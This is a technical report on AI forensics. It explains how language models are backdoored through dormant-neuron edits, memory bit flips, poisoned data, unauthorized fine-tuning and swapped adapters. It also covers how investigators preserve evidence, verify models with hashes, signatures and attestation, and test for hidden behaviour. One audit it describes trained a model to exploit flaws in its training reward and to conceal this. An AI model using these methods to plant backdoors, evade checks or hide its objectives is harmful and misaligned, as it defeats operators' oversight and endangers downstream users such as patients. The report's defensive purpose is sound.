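In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that they could plant a backdoor by altering a few of a model's neurons, without retraining the whole model (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). Their technique, the Lazarus method mentioned earlier, uses dormant neurons, which are small units inside a model that contribute almost nothing to its normal predictions. The altered neurons stayed nearly inactive on ordinary text but produced a short command when the trigger appeared. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the core idea in February.

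Researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. The changed model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of cases with the trigger and in none without it. The researchers needed only 23 examples to make the change, seven of which contained the trigger. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to control. Changing six of its neurons succeeded 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400.

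These percentages come mostly from recorded sessions in which the researchers checked the model's predictions one token at a time, supplying the earlier parts of the command. An agent running freely might do better or worse. The main tests also used a harmless command that printed a message. A short command can still do serious damage by fetching a longer program. The harm then depends much more on the agent's permissions than on the number of altered neurons.

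The researchers tested two edited versions of the Qwen model on ordinary benchmarks, with no trigger present. One version responds to a trigger in the user's request, and the other to a trigger that appears later, while the agent is working.

| Test | Original model | Edited, trigger in request | Edited, trigger during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
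| Terminal-Bench 2.1, computer tasks | 46.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, where the models tried each of 88 tasks once and successes fell from 41 to 37. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. An operator who saw the lower score would have little reason to suspect tampering, especially if the model had also had a routine update.

The stored file is much better evidence, because comparing it with a known-good version shows which weights differ. Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, as does quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Their backdoor instead changes a few groups of weights by a large amount. An operator can use this difference to check a downloaded copy that has been modified and is therefore expected to have a different checksum from the original. It does not distinguish honest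 from malicious fine-tuning, because both can make small changes throughout the model.

The edited neurons may stand out even without an original for comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can identify the anomalous weights. This partly supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct changes are easy to spot, but only for someone who inspects the weights. Outside the file, the best records are storage logs that show who wrote to it and when. An edit like this requires so little computation that it may leave no record of a training job or unusual computing bill.

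An attacker can also make a model repeat a falsehood without using a trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. A test would have exposed the change only if it included a question about that fact.

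People who download an altered model may never have seen the original. The altered copy's checksum can match the one on the download page because the publisher calculated it after making the change. The relevant records are the account that published the copy, the original model listed as its source, and the upload history. The same records matter for the poisoned checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues described. Compromising one widely used model can affect many downstream users (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

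Nobody had observed the Lazarus technique in a real attack, according to *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026).

### Bits flipped in memory

A model's stored file can be intact while the copy in use is damaged. To run a model, a server loads the weights into the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI calculations. Each weight is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some parts of memory so often that bits in neighboring parts flip. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU but does not need permission to open or change the model.

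The effect depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, some bits set a number's scale and others set its finer digits. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 can multiply a weight by 65,536, while flipping a bit that sets the finer digits may barely change it. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports tests on image-recognition models running on an Nvidia A6000. Flipping one scale bit cut accuracy from 80% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing, while flipping bits that set the finer digits had a negligible effect.

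The 0.02% figure was the worst result from 50 attempts. The researchers moved the model in memory by random distances so that the flip hit different weights. An attacker with so little control over which weights change can wreck a model more easily than plant a precise backdoor. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) extends the idea to large language models and raises the possibility that one flip could make a model silently "defect" on the next prompt. It also notes that the faults show up immediately in the output.

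Ordinary tests will detect severe damage, but only if they run on the affected server while the damaged copy is still loaded. A checksum of the stored file will match the known-good version. Restarting the server reloads the weights from that file, which fixes the model but destroys the evidence. The operator may then conclude that the problem was a temporary glitch.

Hardware logs can preserve some evidence. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members that this protection had stopped the GPUHammer attack but that a newer one, GPUThor, could overwhelm it. The stated aim of *GPUThor* (2026) was to test whether the protection Nvidia recommends is secure.

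GPUThor was easy to notice in this setting. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, it forced a protected A6000 to reset about every two hours, which ended every program running on the card. Within a day the card marked itself as needing replacement. The protection also "fixed" two triple-bit errors by choosing the wrong value. This is more worrying, because such an error could leave a wrong weight in memory after an apparent repair.

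A burst of memory errors does not prove an attack, because hardware also fails on its own. To tell an attack from a hardware failure, an investigator needs the error log, the times of any resets, and a list of the other programs that were using the card. If the operator rents computing power, the cloud company may be the only one with that list.

### Unauthorized fine-tuning

In unauthorized fine-tuning, the culprit starts the training or gets an unapproved model into use, whereas poisoning relies on the developer to train the model. This takes permission to run a training job, or enough access to copy the weights, train them elsewhere, and put them back. The model's behavior can change broadly, so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or narrowly, as with a backdoor. A model altered this way can still get normal test scores, as Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show.

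The technical result can be identical whoever does it, but the evidence depends on how the person got access.

**A stolen credential.** An outsider who uses an employee's login appears in the records under that employee's name. Investigators look for logins from unfamiliar places or devices, training jobs the employee does not recognize, newly uploaded data and unexplained computing charges. The intruder may not change any files. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical 2028 attack, intruders use engineers' stolen credentials to study the company's data filters, then publish text designed to get past them. The access logs would show someone reading the filtering code, and the poisoned text would arrive later through the company's normal data collection.

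An insider who misuses legitimate access may leave no suspicious login, because the person, device and working hours are all normal. The useful evidence is a mismatch between what was approved and what was done. For example, the approval might list one dataset and the job record another, or the finished weights might not match any approved job. An insider who can also edit the logs or approve their own requests can remove this evidence, so copies of the records held by another team are more reliable.

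**A swapped adapter.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing its main file. A common type adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, to a table of weights, *W*, in one of the model's layers, so the server calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The adapter file is therefore small and quick to replace.

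If the hospital's supplier uses an adapter to specialize a general model for reading scans, an attacker could replace the adapter and leave the base model unchanged. The base model would still pass a checksum and any test run on it alone. Some servers keep several adapters for different customers, so the hospital could receive altered answers while other customers' answers stayed normal. The investigator has to test the base model together with the adapter the hospital used.

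A swap leaves evidence in the adapter file, its checksum, the server settings that select it, and the log of when the server loaded it. If the attacker puts the original adapter back, the log may be the only evidence left. Someone can also merge an adapter permanently into the main weights. This changes the main file's checksum, and subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the adapter's update, *BA*, apart from rounding. The difference shows that someone merged an adapter, but the approval record is needed to tell whether they were allowed to.

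### Which traces survive

Most of these traces exist only if somebody was keeping the right records before the incident.

| Route | Traces that may survive | How they can be lost or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | An exact copy of the training data, page addresses and collection dates, and checkpoints from before and after the behavior appeared | The developer keeps no copy, the original page disappears, or the poison reads like ordinary text |
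| Poisoned fine-tuning data | The examples, the supplier's name, and the dataset version used for each job | The developer overwrites the dataset or mixes suppliers' data without labels |
| Poisoned pages or tools used for data collection | Recordings of the collecting agent, including any hidden instructions it read | The developer keeps only the final actions and deletes what the agent saw |
| Edited weights | A changed checksum, large differences in a few groups of weights, and logs of who wrote to the file | There is no known-good version, or a later update changes the weights again |
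| Altered copy offered for download | The publisher's account, the upload history, and differences from the declared original | The publisher names no original, or the site removes the copy and its history |
| Bits flipped in memory | The contents of memory while the model is running, hardware error logs, and records of resets | A restart reloads clean weights; the stored file never changed |
| Fine-tuning with a stolen credential | Unusual logins, unfamiliar jobs, uploaded data and computing charges | Logs expire, or the intruder trains a copied model elsewhere |
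| Fine-tuning by an insider | A mismatch between the approval, the job record and the finished weights | The insider edits the logs or approves the job |
| Swapped adapter | The adapter file and checksum, server settings, and loading logs | The attacker restores the old adapter, or the investigator checks only the base model |

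## Securing the evidence and establishing which model was running

Some traces of tampering last for years, but others disappear when a server restarts, so an investigator has to decide what to copy first. The investigator must later be able to show that nobody altered the copies and that they came from the model that caused the harm. Gold warns in *A new day has dawned* (2026) that someone may have poisoned the training data weeks or months before anyone noticed strange behavior.

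### Three levels of access

Investigators can copy only the evidence they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

- White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the records of how the model was made. A developer investigating its own model usually has this.
- Grey-box access means having logs and deployment records, such as system prompts, connected documents and an agent's past actions, but not the weights or training data. This is the usual position of a company that deploys another firm's model.
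- Black-box access means having only inputs and outputs. A regulator or an outside response team often starts here.

Real cases can fall in between. A hospital that downloaded its model has the weights but probably not the training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm, with grey-box access, can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store does not reproduce the behavior by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the behavior to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. A regulator with black-box access can show a pattern of harmful answers but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused them. The provider has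 also updated the model by the time the regulator examines it.

### What to collect first

When investigating ordinary computers, investigators copy memory before disks because the contents of memory are lost sooner. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems by ranking nine kinds of evidence from most to least volatile.

| | Evidence | What determines whether it survives |
|---|---|---|
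| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including the intermediate results of the model's calculations | New work overwrites it within or between requests; recovery usually requires tools installed beforehand |
| 2 | The full text the model received for one answer: system prompt, user's message and retrieved documents | It disappears with the request unless the server logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and calls to tools while in transit | Someone must already be capturing them |
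| 4 | The server's main memory, including the state of the software that runs the model or agent | Ordinary forensic tools can copy it but have trouble interpreting it |
| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | The operator must have turned logging on |
| 6 | Document stores that the model consults | They change as people add, remove or reorganize documents |
| 7 | An agent's memory and the record of its actions | The agent's software must have saved them |
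| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | They are fairly stable, but only for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the record of how the model was made | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the original developer |

Their rule is to collect the most perishable evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would explain more. In a poisoning case, however, the last two rows matter most, and even "stable" evidence can be lost, since a developer may delete old checkpoints to save space. While one person copies memory and logs, another should already be asking whoever holds the weights and training data to keep everything.

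In integrity cases, the copy of the weights loaded in memory should also rank near the top of the list. The stored file is stable, but the loaded copy can differ from it after a bit flip or a swapped adapter, and a restart erases that copy. It can sometimes be recovered. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from main and GPU memory and got all of them running in a laboratory. These were small models, trained on standard collections of images and film reviews. *Achieving Zen*, by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, describes a later tool that reconstructs the program code needed to reuse a recovered model, tested on 21 models including Llama 3. A large commercial model spread across many chips would be harder to capture.

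Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the party first harmed by an incident often cannot get the evidence that best explains it. The provider usually keeps the model's weights and training data, and most of the perishable evidence exists only if someone set up logging beforehand. A hospital, for example, might know which tumors a model missed but be unable to find out why.

The paper calls its procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has tested it across a set of real investigations. The top of the ranking is probably roughly right, because it follows from how computers work. I am less certain that an investigator who can see only the model's inputs and outputs can preserve enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, because the methods are immature.

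### What to record before an incident

For an integrity case, the minimum record is:

- **Hashes of weights and datasets.** A hash is a checksum designed to make a false match practically impossible to produce. The list should include adapters and saved checkpoints, and people who can change the model should not be able to change the list.
- **Training configuration and logs.** These cover the settings, code and dataset version for each training job, and when it ran.
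- **Access logs for storage and fine-tuning services.** They show which accounts read or wrote the files and which started training jobs.
- **Deployment history.** This records which weights, adapter and settings were on which server, and between what times. Without it, nobody can measure the exposure period.
- **System prompts.** The operator needs every version, with its dates and approval.
- **Inputs and outputs, each with the model version.** CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, also recommends logging the time, the user or machine involved, the documents retrieved, the tools used and a session number.

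These records are most useful together. Suppose the hospital learns in June that its model missed a tumor on March 3. The output log gives the model version, and the deployment history gives the hash of the file that was on the server that day. The training log shows which job produced that file, and the approval record shows whether anyone authorized the job. If the output log omits the version, the investigator cannot connect the missed tumor to any of the models on record.

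Rerunning the model may not reproduce the original outputs, because language models usually generate each token partly at random and the documents they retrieve may have changed. CoSAI therefore advises preserving the raw outputs. It also advises tracking which user inputs go into later training data, since a malicious input could otherwise affect the next version of the model unnoticed.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but other operators may never have turned logging on.

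### How hashes and signatures work

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Someone trying to disguise an altered model by trial and error would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a 78-digit number, to find one with the original's hash.

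A hash doesn't show who calculated it, which is why the one on a download page can match an altered model. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys: a private key, which the developer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the developer's signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard way to sign models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

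1. The developer's software calculates a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the manifest, and saves the result in a separate file so that the model itself stays the same.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the manifest or signed it with a different key.
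5. The recipient recalculates the hash of each model file and compares it with the manifest.

A model consists of several files that must belong together, so the developer signs their hashes as a set. The model passes verification only if the signature is valid and all the hashes match. If the developer signed each file separately, a recipient could end up with genuine weights from one version and a genuine configuration from another. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

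The recipient also has to decide whose signature to trust. The people who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter to Hugging Face could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Thieves can also steal keys, so some signing systems issue certificates that expire quickly. CoSAI reports that Nvidia has signed every model in its public catalog since March 2025, but recipients must check the signatures to be protected by them.

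### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier. It doesn't prove that the earlier file was sound.

| What happened | Check against the signed manifest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after signing | Fails | The file no longer has the hash in the manifest |
| Someone poisons the training data | Passes | The developer signed the poisoned model |
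| An insider edits the weights after training but before signing | Passes | The developer signed the edited file |
| Someone flips a bit in memory | Passes | The stored file is unchanged |
| Someone swaps an adapter missing from the manifest | Passes | Nobody checks the adapter |
| A thief signs an altered model with the developer's stolen key | Passes | The signature is valid; only a hash saved earlier would reveal the change |
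| The operator compresses the model with approval | Fails | Compression changes the weights, although nobody has attacked the model |

Poisoning is the most serious gap, because the developer signs the model without knowing it is poisoned. A match can still narrow the search by ruling out changes to the stored file after signing, so investigators can focus on the training data, the adapter or the running copy.

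*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that any change to the weights changes the hash, so a mismatch can't show how large the change was or whether the modified model descends from the original. The investigator has to look for an approved change and, if there is none, compare the weights themselves.

Signing early solves part of this problem. CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Such an edit would leave two different hashes. If the hospital's supplier also saved a hash at deployment, an investigator could find the last point at which the file matched and focus on the logs after it.

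A valid signature on a poisoned model shows that the developer released it, which could help someone bringing a claim against the developer. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it suggests that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", though it acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Bills of materials for AI

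A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. A software bill of materials provides that information by listing a product's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a bill for AI systems. For a model, they include its name, version, producer, hash, training methods and any earlier model it derives from. For a dataset, they include its hash, its sources and the methods used to collect, process and label it.

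An investigator who learned that someone had poisoned a widely used base model could search these bills for other products built on it. A hospital could check the bills to see whether its own scan reader was affected.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance is voluntary, and a bill of materials may lack the detail an investigator most needs, because the guidance tells authors who don't have the model file to mark its hash "unknown". The bill also has no specific field for the system prompt. It describes a version of the model but doesn't record which servers ran it or when, so it can't replace a deployment history. The author may also be mistaken or lying about the sources of the data, and a signature can't rule this out because it only shows who made the statements.

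### Hosted models

A customer who rents a model over the internet has no model file to hash. The provider may return a version name with each answer, but the customer has only the provider's word that the named version produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, configuration, documents and serving conditions that produced it.

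Labels can be wrong when customers buy access through unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests of 24 resellers' endpoints, each a connection to one named model. Researchers compared the endpoints' answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. Two endpoints labeled GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. A customer of one of these resellers could therefore spend weeks investigating the wrong model, though the results don't show that official providers mislabel their models.

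Customers can run their own tests, with limited success. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style were no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its compressed version, and were right only about half the time. Asking the model for its name was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it give another model's name. A statistical comparison of answers detected compression of the smaller models less than a fifth of the time.

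The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens are better evidence, but four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't provide them. A dormant backdoor would probably be even harder to detect with these methods.

Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. In remote attestation, the provider runs its software in a protected area of a processor, where the rest of the machine can't read or alter it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how the processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads, then uses a key tied to the hardware to sign a report containing the hash. The customer checks the signature with certificates from the chip's manufacturer and compares the hash with the expected value. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's hardware extends this protection to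 the GPU, where the weights are.

The basic procedure identifies only the software, so the provider has to add a check on the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that stores the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration inside the attested software and compares the downloaded files with them before starting the model. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also produces a signed statement that links each answer to the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. This statement comes close to the attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want. However, the design hashes the weights only once, at startup, so the hash alone wouldn't reveal a bit that flipped later.

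If the model is secret, the customer also has to get the expected hash from the provider. Imamura points out that the customer then learns only that something with that hash is running, not whether it contains a backdoor. An investigator can still compare two attested hashes to determine whether the same weights were running in March and June.

Imamura proposes auditing the secret material automatically inside protected hardware and publishing signed results. The prototype checked a Python program, not a language model's weights. A developer could run many audits and publish only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require.

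Customers without attestation should save the reported version name, time and settings with every answer. If they suspect tampering, they can ask the provider in writing for the model's hash, its deployment dates, and any adapter or system prompt the provider added. The provider may refuse unless it has already agreed to help, so Gold recommends contracts that cover model integrity and cooperation after an incident.

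### Chain of custody

A chain of custody records who handled each piece of evidence, when and why, from its collection to its use in court. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is harder with digital evidence, because people can copy or alter it without leaving a visible trace. The usual precautions are to hash each item on collection, store the original where nobody can change it, work on a copy, and log every transfer.

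Weights and datasets suit this procedure because they are fixed files. A document store may change every day, so the investigator has to copy it at a known time and can say only what it contained then. If the hospital copies the store on June 10, the copy doesn't show what the model used on March 3. If an item's hash changes after collection, the mismatch shows that the item was altered but not who altered it.

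The logs raise a more difficult problem, because they may come from the people under investigation. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes a recording system for groups of AI agents. One protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the value in the next one. But a chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The proposed system therefore places the recorders outside the agents' control and numbers the entries in order, so that a missing number reveals a gap. An action that bypasses the recorders would still leave no gap in the numbering.

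An operator can get some of this protection with little effort by sending the latest hash in the chain to another team or company every day. An insider could then no longer rewrite last month's log without being caught, though they could still leave something out of today's.

### Stopping the model without losing the evidence

Switching off an altered model stops the exposure period from getting longer, but it also erases the loaded weights and everything else in memory. CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies of evidence, including the weights and the document store, before containing an incident. If the hospital followed this advice literally, a dangerous model might keep reading scans while engineers copied files.

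The hospital can usually avoid the conflict by taking the server out of service without turning it off. It would send new scans to radiologists, disconnect the server from patients' systems, and disable automatic restarts and updates. Engineers could then copy the memory, followed by the logs, settings and stored files. If several servers run the model, they should start with the one that gave the bad answers, because a memory fault or swapped adapter may affect only that machine.

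If nobody can isolate the server quickly and patients are at risk, the hospital should shut it down and record what was lost. Stored weights, datasets and access logs survive a shutdown and are the main evidence of most kinds of tampering. After a memory fault, however, only hardware logs may remain.

With a hosted model, the customer can stop sending requests immediately and keep its own logs. It can't stop the provider from updating or retiring the model, so it should ask the provider that same day to preserve evidence.

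### The privacy cost of full logs

A full log of inputs and outputs would contain every patient's scan and the model's reading of it. Thieves would want such a log, so keeping it as evidence of a possible integrity compromise could expose the hospital to a data breach. Logs can also exist where nobody planned to keep them. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined popular programs for running language models on personal computers and recovered users' prompts in readable text. Murtuza warns that such records may contain medical or financial details that people thought were private, and that investigators must stay within their legal authority.

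CoSAI recommends putting privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding how long to keep data during system design. Deleting logs early protects patients, but it can also remove evidence of an integrity compromise before anyone discovers it. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, the developer took nine months to discover the attack, so a 30-day log would have covered only the last month.

One compromise is to set separate retention periods for hashes and content, as Sardianos and colleagues do in their design. The hospital could delete logged scans after 90 days but keep their hashes for several years. If a patient's medical record still contained the same image file, the hospital could recalculate its hash and show that the model had received that image. Someone could recover a short text message from its hash by guessing the text, hashing each guess and looking for a match. Adding a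 long, secret random number to each message before hashing it prevents this.

If an operator deletes an input and keeps only its hash, the input can't be recovered unless someone else has a copy. If the deleted input contained the trigger for a backdoor, investigators may have lost their best chance of finding it. The operator should therefore suspend automatic deletion of records for the affected model versions as soon as anyone suspects tampering, and restrict who can read those records.

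## Testing a suspect model for hidden behaviour

Once investigators have a safe copy of the suspect model, they can test how it behaves, which a checksum can't show. They should run the tests on an isolated machine, because a backdoored agent could carry out the attacker's command if a test happens to contain the trigger.

There are four main kinds of test, and the choice depends mostly on what the tester has.

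| Kind of test | How it works | What the tester needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral probing | The tester sends many inputs and looks for strange outputs, often with a trusted model for comparison | The ability to query the model, and sometimes the base model too | Triggers that none of the inputs contain |
| Trigger reconstruction | A program searches for a short input that makes the model misbehave | Usually the weights | Triggers that are topics or situations, not fixed text |
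| Inspection of internal activity | The tester measures the model's intermediate calculations as it processes inputs | The weights, and usually inputs that contain the trigger | Backdoors whose trigger nobody has found |
| Trained classifier | A program learns from labeled examples to tell backdoored models from clean ones | The weights, and many clean and backdoored models of the same type | Models and attacks unlike the examples |

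A hospital that rents its model usually can't get the weights, so it can do little more than test the model's behavior, while the developer can try all four methods.

### What a positive or negative result means

A test's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on both rates and on the prior, meaning how likely a backdoor was before the test.

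A hypothetical test catches 90% of backdoors and gives false alarms on 5% of clean models. The table shows its results for 10,000 models if 1% have backdoors and if half do.

| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Backdoored, passed | 10 | 500 |
| Clean, flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Clean, passed | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 90 in 585, about 15% | 4,500 in 4,750, about 95% |
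| Chance that a passed model has a backdoor | 10 in 9,415, about 0.1% | 500 in 5,250, about 10% |

If *p* is the prior probability that a model has a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A prior of 1% might suit a company that tests every model it downloads. Clean models are so common in that setting that false alarms outnumber real detections by more than five to one, so a positive result justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A prior of 50% might suit a hospital that has found an unexplained change to its weight file. A positive result would then be strong evidence of a backdoor, but a negative one would still leave a one-in-ten chance of one, which is too high for a model used to analyse medical images.

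Both priors are guesses, since nobody knows how common integrity compromises are. Investigators should state the prior they used and check whether a different one would change their conclusion.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. With a prior of 1%, positive results from two fully independent tests of this quality would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 77%. Two scanners that look for the same sign will often be wrong about the same models, so positive results from both would raise it less.

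The rates can also change if the attacker knows about the test. If an attacker's precautions cut the detection rate from 90% to 30%, a model that passed would have a 42% chance of being backdoored, given a prior of 50%, so the hospital would have learned very little from the test.

### Probing the model's behavior

A tester who suspects a particular trigger, such as a company's name, can send the same prompts with and without it and compare the answers. Without a particular trigger in mind, the tester would need luck to find one, because many language models recognize more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 30 trillion possible three-token sequences.

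In practice, a backdoor often doesn't need its exact trigger. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in one small model, gemma-3-270m. Other models needed more of the trigger. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact matches.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an exercise Anthropic ran to see whether auditors could find an objective that its researchers had planted in a language model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it, using methods that included searching the data and inspecting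 the model's internal features. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it.

This is evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams received the weights and the data together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Audits in which the testers could only send queries have also missed some planted loyalties.

Queries are more useful when the tester can compare the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to look for poisoning that has no trigger phrase. In the attacks studied, the model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs a certain kind of task. One such model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote. The tester doesn't know the task or the content in advance, and has none of the poisoned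 examples.

The method has two stages:

1. A program gives both models the same text from 141 kinds of task and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. It selects the three tasks on which the models differ most.
2. It collects 90 responses from each model on each of those tasks. It flags the suspect if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect's responses and in none of the base model's.

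The first stage measures how much the two models differ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the models assign probabilities *P* and *Q* to the next token, and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where the sums run over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly and largest when they have no likely tokens in common. Legitimate fine-tuning also makes the models differ, so the second stage has to examine the suspect model's output.

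The method flagged poisoning and named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, or 52%. In many of the rest, the attack had barely worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses on the poisoned task, the method correctly identified 45, or 85%. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Results were similar for Qwen, a second model family, with 61 of 108 correct.

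If half of all suspect models were poisoned, with the same mix of strong and weak attacks as these Llama models, a model that passed would still have about a one-in-three chance of being poisoned. A pass is better evidence against a strong attack than a weak one, and strong attacks are also the most likely to cause harm.

The method can mistake a harmless habit for hidden behaviour. The flagged clean model had learned the phrase "make sure" from honest training data and used it in most of its dialogue summaries. When Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and checked all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because a longer search turns up more harmless habits.

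The auditor must also guess which tasks an attacker might have chosen. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. The method can miss planted content that the base model already uses, such as the word "birds" in verses. It also missed an attack that spread its content across five names, because no single name appeared often enough.

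Sun and colleagues found that access to the weights didn't improve their method. The next-token comparison ranked the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of the 108 models, while comparisons of the two models' internal activity did so for only 25 or 29. Internal activity became much more useful when they also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but an auditor seldom has those. Greater access seemed to help a great deal in Anthropic's exercise, perhaps because the teams could read the training data and investigate anything that looked odd, whereas Sun and colleagues were testing fixed calculations.

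### Reconstructing the trigger

A reconstructed trigger is the most useful result a test can give, because anyone with the model can type it in and check the response. Investigators can then measure the attack success rate and search the training data for the phrase.

Much of the work on this method comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers built collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart without seeing the test collection. The models' tasks ranged from recognizing images to detecting malware, and the program added large language models near the end.

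For an image classifier, a program can search for a small pattern that makes the model give the same label to almost any picture. A clean model should rarely have such a pattern, so finding one is suspicious. Language models are harder to search because text comes in separate tokens, so the program can't adjust a word slightly and measure whether the change brings it closer to a working pattern.

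A team led by Purdue University avoided this problem with BAIT, a method that looks for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to repeat one sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even after a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a sentence and looks for a chain of unusually predictable words.

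The main score in TrojAI was the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, and 1.00 in TrojAI's language model round. The AUC alone doesn't give the detection or false alarm rate, because both depend on the cutoff score an operator chooses for calling a model backdoored.

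BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that it detected 92%, 77% and 43% of the backdoored models in three families. BAIT often returned a benign string that scored higher than the planted response. For a fourth family, it didn't finish within the 24-hour limit.

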